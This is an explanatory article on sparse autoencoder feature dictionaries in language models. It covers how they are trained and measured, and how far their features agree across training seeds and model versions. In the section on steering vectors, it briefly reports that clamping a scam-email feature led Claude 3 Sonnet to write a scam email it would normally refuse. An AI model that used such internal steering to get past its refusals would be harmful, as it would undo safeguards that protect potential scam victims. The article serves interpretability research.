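# Whether sparse feature dictionaries stay useful across training seeds and model versions

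## What a feature dictionary is and what reusing one would require

A sparse feature dictionary is a large set of directions, called features, that together describe a neural network's internal activity at one point in its computation. Researchers extract the features automatically, usually with a small auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and then try to describe each one briefly in plain language, such as "mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge" or "security flaws in code". Dictionaries are used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a network computes its outputs, to trace how a model produces an answer and to change its behaviour by strengthening or weakening a feature.

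A dictionary describes one version of one model. Developers keep training their models, compress them to make them cheaper to run, and eventually replace them. Even if the model doesn't change, training the SAE a second time gives a somewhat different dictionary. How much of the work put into a dictionary can be reused depends on how SAEs work and what people build on them.

### Activations, directions and neurons

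A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, often several thousand, for every token. These numbers are called activations, and we can treat each list as a vector h with d dimensions. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The vector at a given layer is therefore the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

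Interpreting h one neuron at a time, by looking for what makes each neuron's value large, often fails because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Polysemanticity also makes weights harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

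The usual explanation combines two hypotheses. The first, the linear representation hypothesis, is that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, which need not line up with any single neuron. An activation is then roughly a weighted sum, h ≈ Σ αᵢφᵢ, where φᵢ is the direction for a concept and αᵢ is its strength on this input. The second, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model uses many more of these directions than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are nearly so, and these interfere little as long as few concepts occur at once. In InceptionV1, for example, one layer has a clean car detector, and the next layer spreads the car signal over neurons that mostly detect dogs. Later layers can still tell the two apart as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture.

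Overlapping directions also interfere with each other, which is why simple linear readouts recover features poorly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the smallest case, in which two rarely present features share one dimension. Every linear readout then leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. A readout that also sets negative values to zero recovers both features almost perfectly as they become rarer.

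Neither hypothesis is settled, but an SAE returns a list of directions whether or not they are true. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists concepts that models seem to store in nonlinear form and points out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature.

### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

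To train an SAE, researchers run the model over a large body of text, record h at one chosen place, and fit two maps to the recordings. The first map, the encoder, turns h into a longer vector z:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

The entries of z are the latents. There are more of them than h has dimensions, commonly by a factor of between two and sixteen, and in the largest dictionaries by far more. Each row of W_enc is one latent's encoder vector. The latent takes the dot product of that row with h and adds a bias, and then σ, the sparsity rule, sets most of the results to zero. The second map, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the few latents that remain:

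ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a latent's decoder vector, a direction in the model's activation space. The reconstruction ĥ is a fixed offset plus a few of these vectors, each scaled by how strongly its latent fired. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the average squared error ‖h − ĥ‖².

In a ReLU SAE, σ sets negative values to zero and the loss includes a second term:

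loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

This L1 penalty is a proxy for the number of active latents, which gradient descent cannot minimize directly because a count has zero gradient almost everywhere. An SAE could reduce the penalty without becoming sparser by making all of z smaller and the decoder vectors longer to compensate. Researchers prevent this by fixing the decoder vectors at length one or, as Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, by multiplying each latent's penalty by the length of its decoder vector. The penalty also pulls every active latent towards zero, so a ReLU SAE tends to underestimate how strongly a feature is present.

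A TopK SAE avoids the penalty. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) keep the k largest latents for each token (k is typically 32 to about 150), set the rest to zero, and train on the reconstruction error alone. Whether a latent fires therefore depends on the other latents as well as on its own input. This matters for reuse because a change to the model that strengthens some latents can push others out of the top k, even if nothing about their own features has changed. A third common design, the JumpReLU SAE, avoids this by giving each latent its own learned threshold.

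An SAE scores well on both losses if it rebuilds h from a few pieces, whether or not those pieces mean anything. Training starts from random weights set by a seed, so two runs on the same data can end with different dictionaries, and Barez and colleagues note that they often do.

### Measuring the fit

The plainest measure of fit compares the SAE's error with the error of a trivial guess, the average activation h̄:

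FVU = E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

This ratio is the fraction of variance unexplained, and one minus the ratio is the explained variance. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then an Anthropic production model. Each SAE explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token.

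Explained variance gives the most weight to the directions along which activations vary most, which the model may use little. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE from earlier work by Braun and colleagues that had 593 latents near one high-variance direction. Disturbing that direction anywhere after the first token barely changed the model's output.

A second test therefore measures the effect on the model's behaviour. One runs the model on some text, replaces h with ĥ at the chosen layer, and lets the remaining layers finish from there. The rise in next-token loss over the untouched model measures how much of what the model needed was lost by the SAE. This number is hard to judge on its own, so many papers report "loss recovered", a scale on which the original model scores 100% and a model whose activations at that layer are all zero scores 0%. This scale makes SAEs look better than they are,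 because zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. When Gao and colleagues inserted the reconstructions from their SAE of 16 million latents into GPT-4, it scored 98.2%, yet the resulting loss was that of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. They prefer to report this equivalent training compute, which shows the drop in performance more clearly.

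### Where labels come from

A trained SAE is only a pair of matrices and their biases. To learn what a latent stands for, researchers run the model over a large corpus, note where the latent fires, and ask a language model to describe what those passages have in common. *SAEBench* (Karvonen et al., 2025) uses a typical method, which gives the explainer model the passages on which the latent fires most strongly, plus others sampled with a probability that rises with activation, all with the activating tokens highlighted.

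The next step is to score the label. In detection scoring, a second model reads the label and a shuffled set of unmarked passages, then predicts which passages activate the latent. *SAEBench* uses fourteen passages per latent: ten random ones, two from the strongest activations and two from the weighted sample. The score reflects how often the predictions are right. A model that picked nothing would still be right about most of the random passages, so the score means little without a baseline. In a related method, fuzzing, the model sees passages with particular tokens marked and predicts whether the latent fires on them.

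A label can score well and still be wrong. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier scoring scheme gave the label "stop" a high score because the label covered every case where the feature fired, and the scheme deducted little for the many cases where the label applied but the feature did not fire. Scores also depend on which examples the explainer sees. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo and colleagues (2024) got clearly better scores by sampling from the whole range of activation strengths than by showing only the top examples. Shi and colleagues report the most worrying control, in which Korznikov and colleagues froze parts of the SAE at their random starting values, or held the decoder close to them, and trained the rest. Labels for these SAEs scored 0.87, against 0.90 for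 fully trained ones. A good label score is therefore decent evidence that a description matches a latent's firing, but weak evidence that training found a direction the model itself uses.

### What a library holds

A feature library is a dictionary kept for reuse, along with its labels and whatever people have built on it. A new model must meet quite different conditions for each part to be reusable.

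Reusing an SAE's weights on a new model requires activations of the same length d, taken from the corresponding place in the network. If the new model is wider, W_enc h is undefined. Even two models of the same width can use unrelated coordinates, because no operation in the residual stream singles out the individual axes. In that case the old encoder still produces numbers, but they are meaningless. The biases and thresholds also assume activations of roughly the same magnitude as those the SAE was trained on.

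Reusing the labels only requires each latent to keep firing on the same kind of text. But a label records past observations on one corpus, and the file doesn't show when it is out of date. Someone has to run the new model and check what text the latent fires on.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a named property, such as whether a passage is in French, from activations or latents. A probe trained on latents keeps working only if those latents keep their meaning and scale. If a latent's values increase, for example, a probe that flags everything above a fixed cutoff will wrongly flag some passages. The model does not have to use the property for the probe to work.

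A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and a latent's decoder vector can serve as one. One can also steer by clamping the latent itself at a high value. When Templeton and colleagues did this with a latent for scam emails, Claude 3 Sonnet could write a scam email that it would normally refuse to write. For steering to work in a new model, every layer after the intervention has to respond to the direction much as before. A latent could therefore fire on the right inputs in the new model and still fail to steer it.

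Circuit descriptions have the strictest requirements for reuse. They record how latents in several layers act on one another to produce a behaviour, so every latent and the connections between them must survive. Shi and colleagues describe circuits for subject-verb agreement, found by Marks and colleagues in a model with 70 million parameters, that need about 100 latents to account for most of the behaviour. Circuit descriptions also depend on what the dictionaries missed. The subject-verb circuits include the SAEs' reconstruction errors as extra nodes, and removing the error nodes for the residual stream badly disrupts the model.

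### The hope of a lasting catalogue

The hope of reusing features across models predates SAEs for language models. Olah and colleagues suggested in 2020 that if different networks form the same features, researchers might be able to observe and catalogue a "periodic table of visual features" across models. If networks mostly do not, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models "and hope they stop changing every year".

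*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) ties the idea to safety, saying that "the ability to enumerate over all features would be a powerful primitive" for establishing what a model will or will not do. With a complete list, one could argue that no circuit for deliberate deception exists, which is a stronger claim than that nobody has found one. Templeton and colleagues thought their own list was probably orders of magnitude short, and that a full one would take more compute than training the model. Whether a list made for one model would still hold for the next is a separate question. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, where models arrive at similar algorithms but encode them differently, from strong universality, where the internal representations themselves converge. Researchers would need strong universality to reuse the directions in a successor model more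 or less as they stand, though weak universality would still help them know what to look for.

Later users of a dictionary may include AI systems. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) presents InterpAgent, a system that proposes an explanation for a feature, tests it and revises it. The paper suggests re-evaluating the public collection on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts dictionaries and their labels, as a next step. Such agents could keep an old dictionary's labels current as well as use them. Their work would need checking, because *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that the conclusions of such systems can vary substantially between runs and that there is often no agreed right answer to compare them with.

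### Four kinds of change

The smallest change is to keep the model fixed and retrain the SAE on the same activations with a new seed. Any differences between the two resulting dictionaries must come from the SAE's training, so comparing them shows how much a dictionary reflects the model rather than the particular training run.

Further training starts from the model's existing weights and changes them, as when a developer turns a pretrained base model into a chat model that follows instructions. Width, depth and layer order normally stay the same, so the old SAE still runs. But it can suffer from feature drift, where a latent begins to fire at different times, or more or less strongly, than it did when someone wrote its label.

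Compression aims to reduce the memory or computation a model needs while keeping its behaviour the same, for instance by storing its weights with fewer bits (quantisation) or deleting some of them (pruning). This also shifts the activations, so the dictionary could fit the compressed model less well even if the model's answers look unchanged.

A newly pretrained model starts from fresh random weights and often has a different width, number of layers and tokenizer. Its coordinates have no built-in correspondence to the old model's, so reusing the old directions first requires a map between the two spaces. Publishers have so far tended to release new dictionaries for each model generation. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope for its Gemma 2 models. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes its successor, Gemma Scope 2, as covering the whole Gemma 3 family, from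 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Neuronpedia now lists another set for Gemma 4.

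## How to tell whether two dictionaries contain the same features

If two SAEs of the same size are trained on the same activations with different seeds, comparing latents that share an index tells us nothing, because the order of the latents is arbitrary. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that we can shuffle the rows of an encoder and apply the same shuffle to the columns of its decoder. Every reconstruction stays the same, although the shuffled weights look unrelated to the originals. Before measuring how much two dictionaries agree, we need to work out which latent in the first corresponds to which in the second.

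### Pairing the latents

Most methods compare decoder vectors. They first scale every vector to length one, because doubling a vector's length and halving its latent's activation leaves the latent's output unchanged. They then compute the cosine of the angle between every vector in one dictionary and every vector in the other. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Two dictionaries of 16,384 latents each give about 268 million cosines.

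Two common methods use cosine similarity to pair latents across dictionaries. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent in the first dictionary with the most similar latent in the second. This takes little compute, but several latents can end up with the same partner. One-to-one matching gives every latent its own partner and chooses the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing exactly, in time that grows with the cube of the number of latents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) reports that this took a few hours on an ordinary multi-core processor for dictionaries of 65,536 latents.

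The choice of method matters little in practice. Paulo and Belrose matched essentially the same share of features with both methods. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the two methods produced nearly identical sets of matched features, with an overlap of 0.978, where 1 means identical sets.

Both methods return a partner for every latent, however poor the match, so the last step is to apply a threshold. The usual threshold is a cosine of 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees. Two unrelated directions are unlikely to reach it by chance, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions they are almost always close to 90 degrees apart. The threshold also suits the data that Paulo and Belrose describe, in which matched pairs fall into a high-similarity cluster and a low-similarity cluster with few in between. They match decoder vectors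 and encoder vectors separately, and call a feature shared only if both runs choose the same partner and both cosines reach 0.7.

A threshold of 0.7 won't necessarily suit every dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) sets the threshold by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time, and checking whether the reconstruction improves. A latent that the smaller SAE lacks should improve the reconstruction, while one it already has should worsen it by adding the same information twice. For two Gemma Scope dictionaries, this test put the threshold at about 0.4. Gerasimov and colleagues found that as they raised the threshold, the share of features counted as stable fell steadily, but the ranking of SAE types stayed the same. Comparisons made at the same threshold are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

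### Three scores

The simplest score is the shared fraction, the proportion of latents whose match passes the threshold. Song and colleagues propose an alternative that needs no threshold, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For dictionaries A and B with n latents each,

PW-MCC(A, B) = (1/n) · max_π Σᵢ |cos(aᵢ, b_π(i))|

where aᵢ and bⱼ are decoder vectors and π ranges over all one-to-one pairings. In words, it is the average cosine under the best pairing. With more than two runs, one averages over all pairs of runs, and Song and colleagues found two or three runs enough for a steady estimate.

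A small example in the plane shows how the two scores differ. Dictionary A has three vectors, at 0, 90 and 225 degrees. Dictionary B has vectors at 10, 150 and 230 degrees. These are the cosines:

| | B at 10° | B at 150° | B at 230° |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 0° | 0.985 | −0.866 | −0.643 |
| A at 90° | 0.174 | 0.500 | −0.766 |
| A at 225° | −0.819 | 0.259 | 0.996 |

The best one-to-one pairing is along the diagonal, with cosines of 0.985, 0.5 and 0.996. The mean is high, at 0.83, even though only two of the three pairs pass 0.7 and A's vector at 90 degrees has no real counterpart in B.

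The mean measures how close the dictionaries are overall, and the shared fraction measures how many individual entries have a replacement. The two can differ much more than they do here. If every matched cosine were 0.69, the mean would be 0.69 and the shared fraction would be zero. If 69% of the vectors were identical and the rest were at right angles to their partners, the mean would be the same but the shared fraction would be 69%. Most labels could then be carried from one dictionary to the other, whereas none could in the first case.

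Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, report a real case similar to the first. They compared an SAE trained on 5 million tokens with one trained on 500 million, both on Gemma 2 2B. The average matched decoder cosine was 0.454. Matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner for 66.6% of latents, but only 2.2% passed the 0.7 rule. Agreement on a partner shows that it was the best candidate available, but the best candidate may still not be close.

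Song and colleagues use the absolute value in PW-MCC so that a vector and its exact opposite count as the same feature. This makes sense for methods whose coefficients can be negative, but an SAE latent's activation can't be, so latents with opposite decoder vectors push the model in opposite directions. In the example, A's vector at 90 degrees has an absolute cosine of 0.766 with B's vector at 230. Nearest-neighbour matching on absolute values would therefore find a counterpart for all three of A's vectors, with two of them matched to the same vector in B. The "fraction paired" score in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) is computed this way, though the paper also reports the stricter encoder-and-decoder score. Such accidental matches are much rarer in high dimensions than in the plane.

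Neither score tells the owner of a library which entries to trust. For that, Gerasimov and colleagues estimate a reappearance probability for each feature. They train one anchor SAE and N others from different seeds, keeping the data and its order the same. If X of the N others contain a decoder vector with a cosine of at least 0.7 to the anchor's vector, the estimate is

p̂ = X / N

They call a feature stable if p̂ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. Their main experiment uses 95 comparison runs, far more than most projects could run, and the stable label is less reliable with fewer. With eight, a feature must appear in all eight to count as stable, and one whose true probability is only 0.75 would do so about 10% of the time.

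### What chance alone produces

Even two sets of random vectors have some agreement, because the best of many candidates is always better than a typical one. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. The largest of n such values lies roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average, so the best match among n random vectors has a cosine of about

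√(2 ln n / d)

For 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, this approximation gives 0.16, slightly above the true average of about 0.14. With the same number of latents in 128 dimensions, chance alone would give well over 0.3. A cosine of 0.4 is therefore strong evidence of a relationship in a wide model but weak evidence in a narrow one.

*Research update: sparse autoencoder features are bimodal*, an early blog post, uses this baseline to compare a dictionary of 1,024 features with one of 8,192, both trained on a 128-dimensional layer of a tiny language model. The best-match cosines had one peak near 1 and another near 0.3. The lower peak was almost identical to what random dictionaries of the same sizes produced, so those features matched the second dictionary no better than random vectors would. They could be noise, dead latents, which never fire, or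 real patterns that the second SAE missed.

Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, derives a more exact baseline, which is within 0.03% of the values measured for random dictionaries in 128 to 1,024 dimensions. Liu then reports agreement as a multiple of chance. On a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113, the average best-match cosine between TopK SAEs eventually reached 0.73, or 2.44 times the random value. On a layer of Pythia-410M, SAEs of several sizes reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random value. These multiples are still hard to compare between models because their maximum depends on the random value. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so where chance gives 0.30, the multiple cannot exceed 3.3.

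Comparing agreement with a chance baseline can show that an SAE that seems fully trained is not. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares every agreement score with the score that random dictionaries get on the same measure. In runs with limited compute on a stored set of activations, reconstruction looked converged while the similarity between decoders was still within 1.5% of chance. If chance gave 0.300, for example, the trained dictionaries scored no more than about 0.305. Longer training raised the agreement between decoders, but agreement in when latents fired and what they did lagged behind. Liu saw the same order in the arithmetic model, where reconstruction levelled off by epoch 20 and agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. Good reconstruction is therefore no evidence that a second run would find the same features.

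The chance baseline has to use the same matching method as the score. One-to-one matching pairs some latents with a partner other than their nearest neighbour, so its chance level is lower than that of nearest-neighbour matching. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks trained to solve physics equations, gets its baseline by running the same Hungarian matching on two random Gaussian dictionaries of the same size. Five seeds give ten pairs of runs, but each run appears in four of them, so the ten scores are not independent. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation* accounts for this dependence.

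Agreement above a random baseline can still be misleading. Some training recipes periodically reset dead latents, and Liu found that this briefly raised agreement to 0.888 at epoch 10, before it fell below the level reached without resetting. Resetting often points the dead latent at an input that the SAE reconstructs badly. Two runs on the same data could easily choose similar inputs, which would make their dictionaries look alike before either had learned much.

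### Whether matched latents do the same thing

A decoder vector shows what a latent writes but not when it fires. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) deliberately broke a copy of an SAE by shuffling the encoder vectors among its latents while keeping every decoder vector in place. Each latent in the copy had a decoder cosine of exactly 1 with its original, so the two dictionaries would have looked identical if compared by their decoders alone. Yet when Li removed each latent and its counterpart in turn, the effects differed in all 640 pairs tested.

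Li's main experiment applies this removal test to SAEs trained from different seeds on two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn an image into a set of vectors. Li subtracts everything one latent contributes at the chosen layer, runs the remaining layers and records how the output changes. After restoring the activations, Li repeats this with the latent's match in the other SAE. Li then divides the squared distance between the two changes by the squared size of the first. A pair passes if the result is at most 0.25, meaning the difference between the two effects is at most half the size of the first effect.

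In three combinations of model, layer and dictionary size, 12%, 41% and 70% of matched pairs passed. None passed when Li matched latents to an SAE with random decoder vectors or shuffled the partners among trained latents, so the passes reflect something the SAEs learned. But a high cosine did not guarantee a pass. In the setting with the lowest pass rate, 208 of the 512 pairs whose encoder and decoder cosines both exceeded 0.7 failed.

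A formula explains most of these failures. At the layer where the SAE sits, the mismatch between what two latents contribute is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the decoder cosine, ρ measures how similar the two latents' activations are across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall activation strengths. For two latents that fire equally strongly (r = 1) and have a decoder cosine of 0.95, the mismatch is about 0.20 if ρ is also 0.95, which meets the 0.25 limit, but 0.48 if ρ is 0.8, which exceeds it.

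By this formula, the mismatch is at least 1 − (cρ)², even with the most favourable ratio of strengths. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 therefore has a mismatch of at least 0.51, even if the two latents fire together perfectly. Li's rule for predicting a pass from directions alone, fitted to a separate set of pairs, requires a decoder cosine of 0.96. The usual threshold of 0.7 is reasonable for finding related latents, but much too low to assume that one can replace another in an intervention.

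Checking the contributions at the layer takes less compute than running the rest of the network, and it predicted the outcome wrongly for at most 1.3% of pairs on the first set of test images. It can miss cases where later layers magnify a small difference. One pair had a mismatch of 0.178 at the layer and 0.451 at the output, and the disagreement persisted on new images. Li trained these SAEs on only 4,000 images, and in one setting they had more than 500 latents active per token, far more than in most SAEs for language models. The pass rates may not carry over to language models, but the formula holds for any SAE whose decoder vectors have length one.

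### Whether matched latents get the same label

Labels are what most users of a library read first. Song and colleagues matched two TopK SAEs of 16,384 latents trained on Pythia-160M, generated a label for each latent separately, and asked a language model to rate how similar the two labels in a pair were, from 1 to 10. They averaged the ratings over 20 sampled pairs in each range of cosines:

| Cosine of the matched pair | Average rating of the labels | Share of all pairs |
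|---|---|---|
| 0.58 to 1 | 8.3 | 83.3% |
| 0.34 to 0.58 | 4.1 | 8.7% |
| 0.20 to 0.34 | 3.3 | 6.0% |
| 0.11 to 0.20 | 2.2 | 1.9% |
| 0.07 to 0.11 | 1.7 | 0.2% |

Features with more similar directions clearly tend to have more similar labels. The table can't show whether 0.7 is a good threshold, because its top range runs from 0.58 to 1 and holds 83% of the pairs. Paulo and Belrose give examples from other dictionaries. In one pair, with a cosine of 0.75, both labels describe percent signs after numbers. In another, with a cosine of 0.44, one label describes abbreviated places and institutions in legal citations, and the other is just "punctuation marks". They chose the low-cosine examples because one label was good and the other poor, so these examples don't show how often such mismatches occur.

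Similar labels are weaker evidence of a shared feature than similar behaviour. Two latents that fire on different kinds of legal text might both get the label "legal language", and SAEs with partly random weights can get label scores almost as high as those of trained SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Many of the latents still got labels with high detection scores, but a reproducibility check showed that few of the features reappeared from seed to seed across a wide range of thresholds.

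Agreement between training runs is limited evidence that an SAE has found real features. Song and colleagues tested PW-MCC on artificial data built from known features and found that agreement between runs rose and fell with recovery of those features, provided that the SAE had as many latents as there were features to find. Recovery can't be checked this way on real activations, because their true features are unknown.

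### The shared seed in Gemma Scope

All of these scores assume that the two SAEs started from different random weights. *Gemma Scope* (2024), the report on Google DeepMind's dictionaries for Gemma 2, lists as an open problem whether features persist from one layer to the next and can be matched up. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) addresses this with a method called SAE Match. Because activations grow larger in later layers, the method first rescales each latent's weights using its firing threshold. It then finds the one-to-one pairing of latents with the smallest squared difference between weights. The paper reports that many features persist over several layers. When a language model compared the labels of matched latents, it rated almost none the same in the early layers, but more after the tenth.

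Paulo and Belrose later learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed. They concluded that the positive results of Balagansky and colleagues probably depend on this shared seed. Activations in neighbouring layers are similar because each layer only adds to the residual stream. Two SAEs that begin with the same weights and train on similar activations could well learn the same features, even if two SAEs initialized independently would not.

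Matches between SAEs trained from the same seed can still be real. If two latents in neighbouring layers fire together and have the same label, they share a feature, even if the common seed led both SAEs to it. The latents also didn't just stay where they started, since Balagansky and colleagues found a large mismatch when they compared latents by index without any matching. But the common seed probably raises the match rate, making features look more persistent than they would in independently trained dictionaries. Training each layer's SAE with a different seed and repeating the matching would show by how much.

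The same problem may affect other comparisons. Ghosh and colleagues print three example pairs from their SAEs trained on different amounts of data, and in two of them the matched latents have the same index, 2782 in one pair and 1507 in the other. With thousands of latents in each SAE, this would be very unlikely if the runs were independent, so the SAEs probably began from the same weights. If so, even the 2.2% of features that passed the strict rule may have matched partly because of those shared starting weights.

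## How far dictionaries from different seeds agree

Several groups have trained SAEs that differ only in their seed, to see how much of a dictionary depends on its random starting weights. The share of features that two runs have in common ranges from under 2% for some TopK SAEs to over 90% for some ReLU SAEs. This share depends on the model, the SAE's settings and the matching rule, but in most of these experiments a sizeable part of the dictionary would not reappear in a second run.

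### How much two runs share

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of an MLP (feedforward block) in Pythia-160M. They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. Under their strict matching rule, which compares encoders as well as decoders, 42% of latents had a counterpart in the other SAE. The figure was 30% for a larger SAE, with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B.

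A feature missing from a second run might still appear in a third. To check this, Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia activations and compared all 36 pairs. About 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each run, only about 1% would go unmatched in all eight. So latents must differ greatly in how likely they are to reappear.

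Gerasimov and colleagues measured these differences with 96 TopK SAEs, trained on layer 7 of GPT-2's residual stream with 16,384 latents and k = 64. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%, and the rest fell in between. A separate sweep in the same paper gives 45% stable and 8% unstable for the same model, layer, and dictionary size, so these percentages could easily be off by several points.

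The average reappearance probability was about 0.75, so a single new run should contain about 75% of the features on average. The comparable figure from Paulo and Belrose is 42%. Part of the gap comes from the matching rule, since Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder vectors. The two experiments also used different models, places in the network and dictionary sizes.

In both experiments the runs used the same data order, which could make the dictionaries look more alike than fully independent ones would. But a shared order isn't enough to produce agreement, because few features reappeared when Gerasimov and colleagues used a GPT-2 with random weights. The agreement in their main experiment must therefore depend on structure that GPT-2 learned in training.

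Song and colleagues report a PW-MCC of 0.82 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma 2 2B. These are average cosines, so they can't be compared directly with the share of features that match across seeds. They also come from the value of k that gave the highest agreement among the six tried, so a typical SAE would probably score lower.

The training recipe can affect agreement more than the model does. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three TopK SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia-70M and found that 64% of features had a decoder match in both other runs. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports that, in ordinary TopK SAEs on the same layer of the same model, fewer than 2% of live features passed the strict rule and fewer than 10% passed on decoder similarity alone. The average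 best-match cosine was at most 0.32, compared with about 0.2 by chance. Its dictionaries were twice as wide, but width alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Shorter training or a different data order for each seed could explain it.

| Study | Model and place | Latents | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, MLP | 32,768 | 42% shared (encoder and decoder) |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP | 131,000 | 30% shared (encoder and decoder) |
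| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | 75% found in an average other run (decoder) |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, residual stream | 8,192 | 64% found in both other runs (decoder) |
| *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders* | Pythia-70M, residual stream | 16,384 | under 2% shared (encoder and decoder) |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, residual stream | 16,384 | average cosine 0.82 |
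| Song and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, residual stream | 65,536 | average cosine 0.79 |

### What raises and lowers agreement

The clearest pattern is that TopK SAEs agree less when more latents are active per token. Paulo and Belrose saw this on Pythia-160M. In the GPT-2 experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues, raising k from 32 to 80 lowered the stable share from 62% to 50% and raised the unstable share from 5% to 12%. Lim and colleagues found that 64% of features were stable at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128, but only 3.4% at k = 256. Most latents in the k = 256 dictionaries never fired, and only about 16% of those that did were stable, so the dead latents don't explain the drop. A lower threshold suited to those dictionaries didn't close the gap either.

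Lowering k does not always improve agreement, however. Song and colleagues tried values from 20 to 640 and found the highest agreement at k = 20 on Pythia-160M but at k = 80 on the larger Gemma 2 2B, where the two smallest values did worse. They suggest that with too few active latents, an SAE has to merge some features and ignore others, and which ones it merges or ignores may differ between runs.

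The effect of dictionary width is less consistent. Paulo and Belrose found that wider SAEs on Pythia-160M shared a smaller fraction of their features. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the width on three models and got mixed results:

| Model and layer | Stable, 16,384 latents | Stable, 65,536 latents | Unstable, 16,384 latents | Unstable, 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 34% | 39% | 22% | 9% |
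| GPT-2, layer 7 | 45% | 43% | 8% | 5% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 48% | 43% | 3% | 4% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 42% | 63% | 14% | 5% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51% | 32% | 6% | 47% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 10 | 46% | 46% | 6% | 11% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 7 | 65% | 59% | 4% | 2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 56% | 48% | 1% | 2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 68% | 51% | 1% | 2% |

The stable share fell as dictionaries got wider in seven of the nine cases, though only slightly in two of them. The two cases where it didn't fall were both at layer 4, the earliest layer tested in GPT-2 and Pythia. In layer 7 of Pythia-160M, the unstable share jumped from 10% at 32,768 latents to 47% at 65,536. Such a sudden jump may mean that many latents died or had too little training, rather than that width itself is harmful.

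A wider dictionary usually has more stable features in total, even when a smaller share of its features is stable. In layer 7 of Gemma 2 2B, 65% of the latents are stable in the SAE with 16,384 latents, or about 10,700 features, compared with 59% in the SAE with 65,536, or about 38,500. Using the wider SAE to build a feature library would therefore add stable features, but also more entries that might not reappear.

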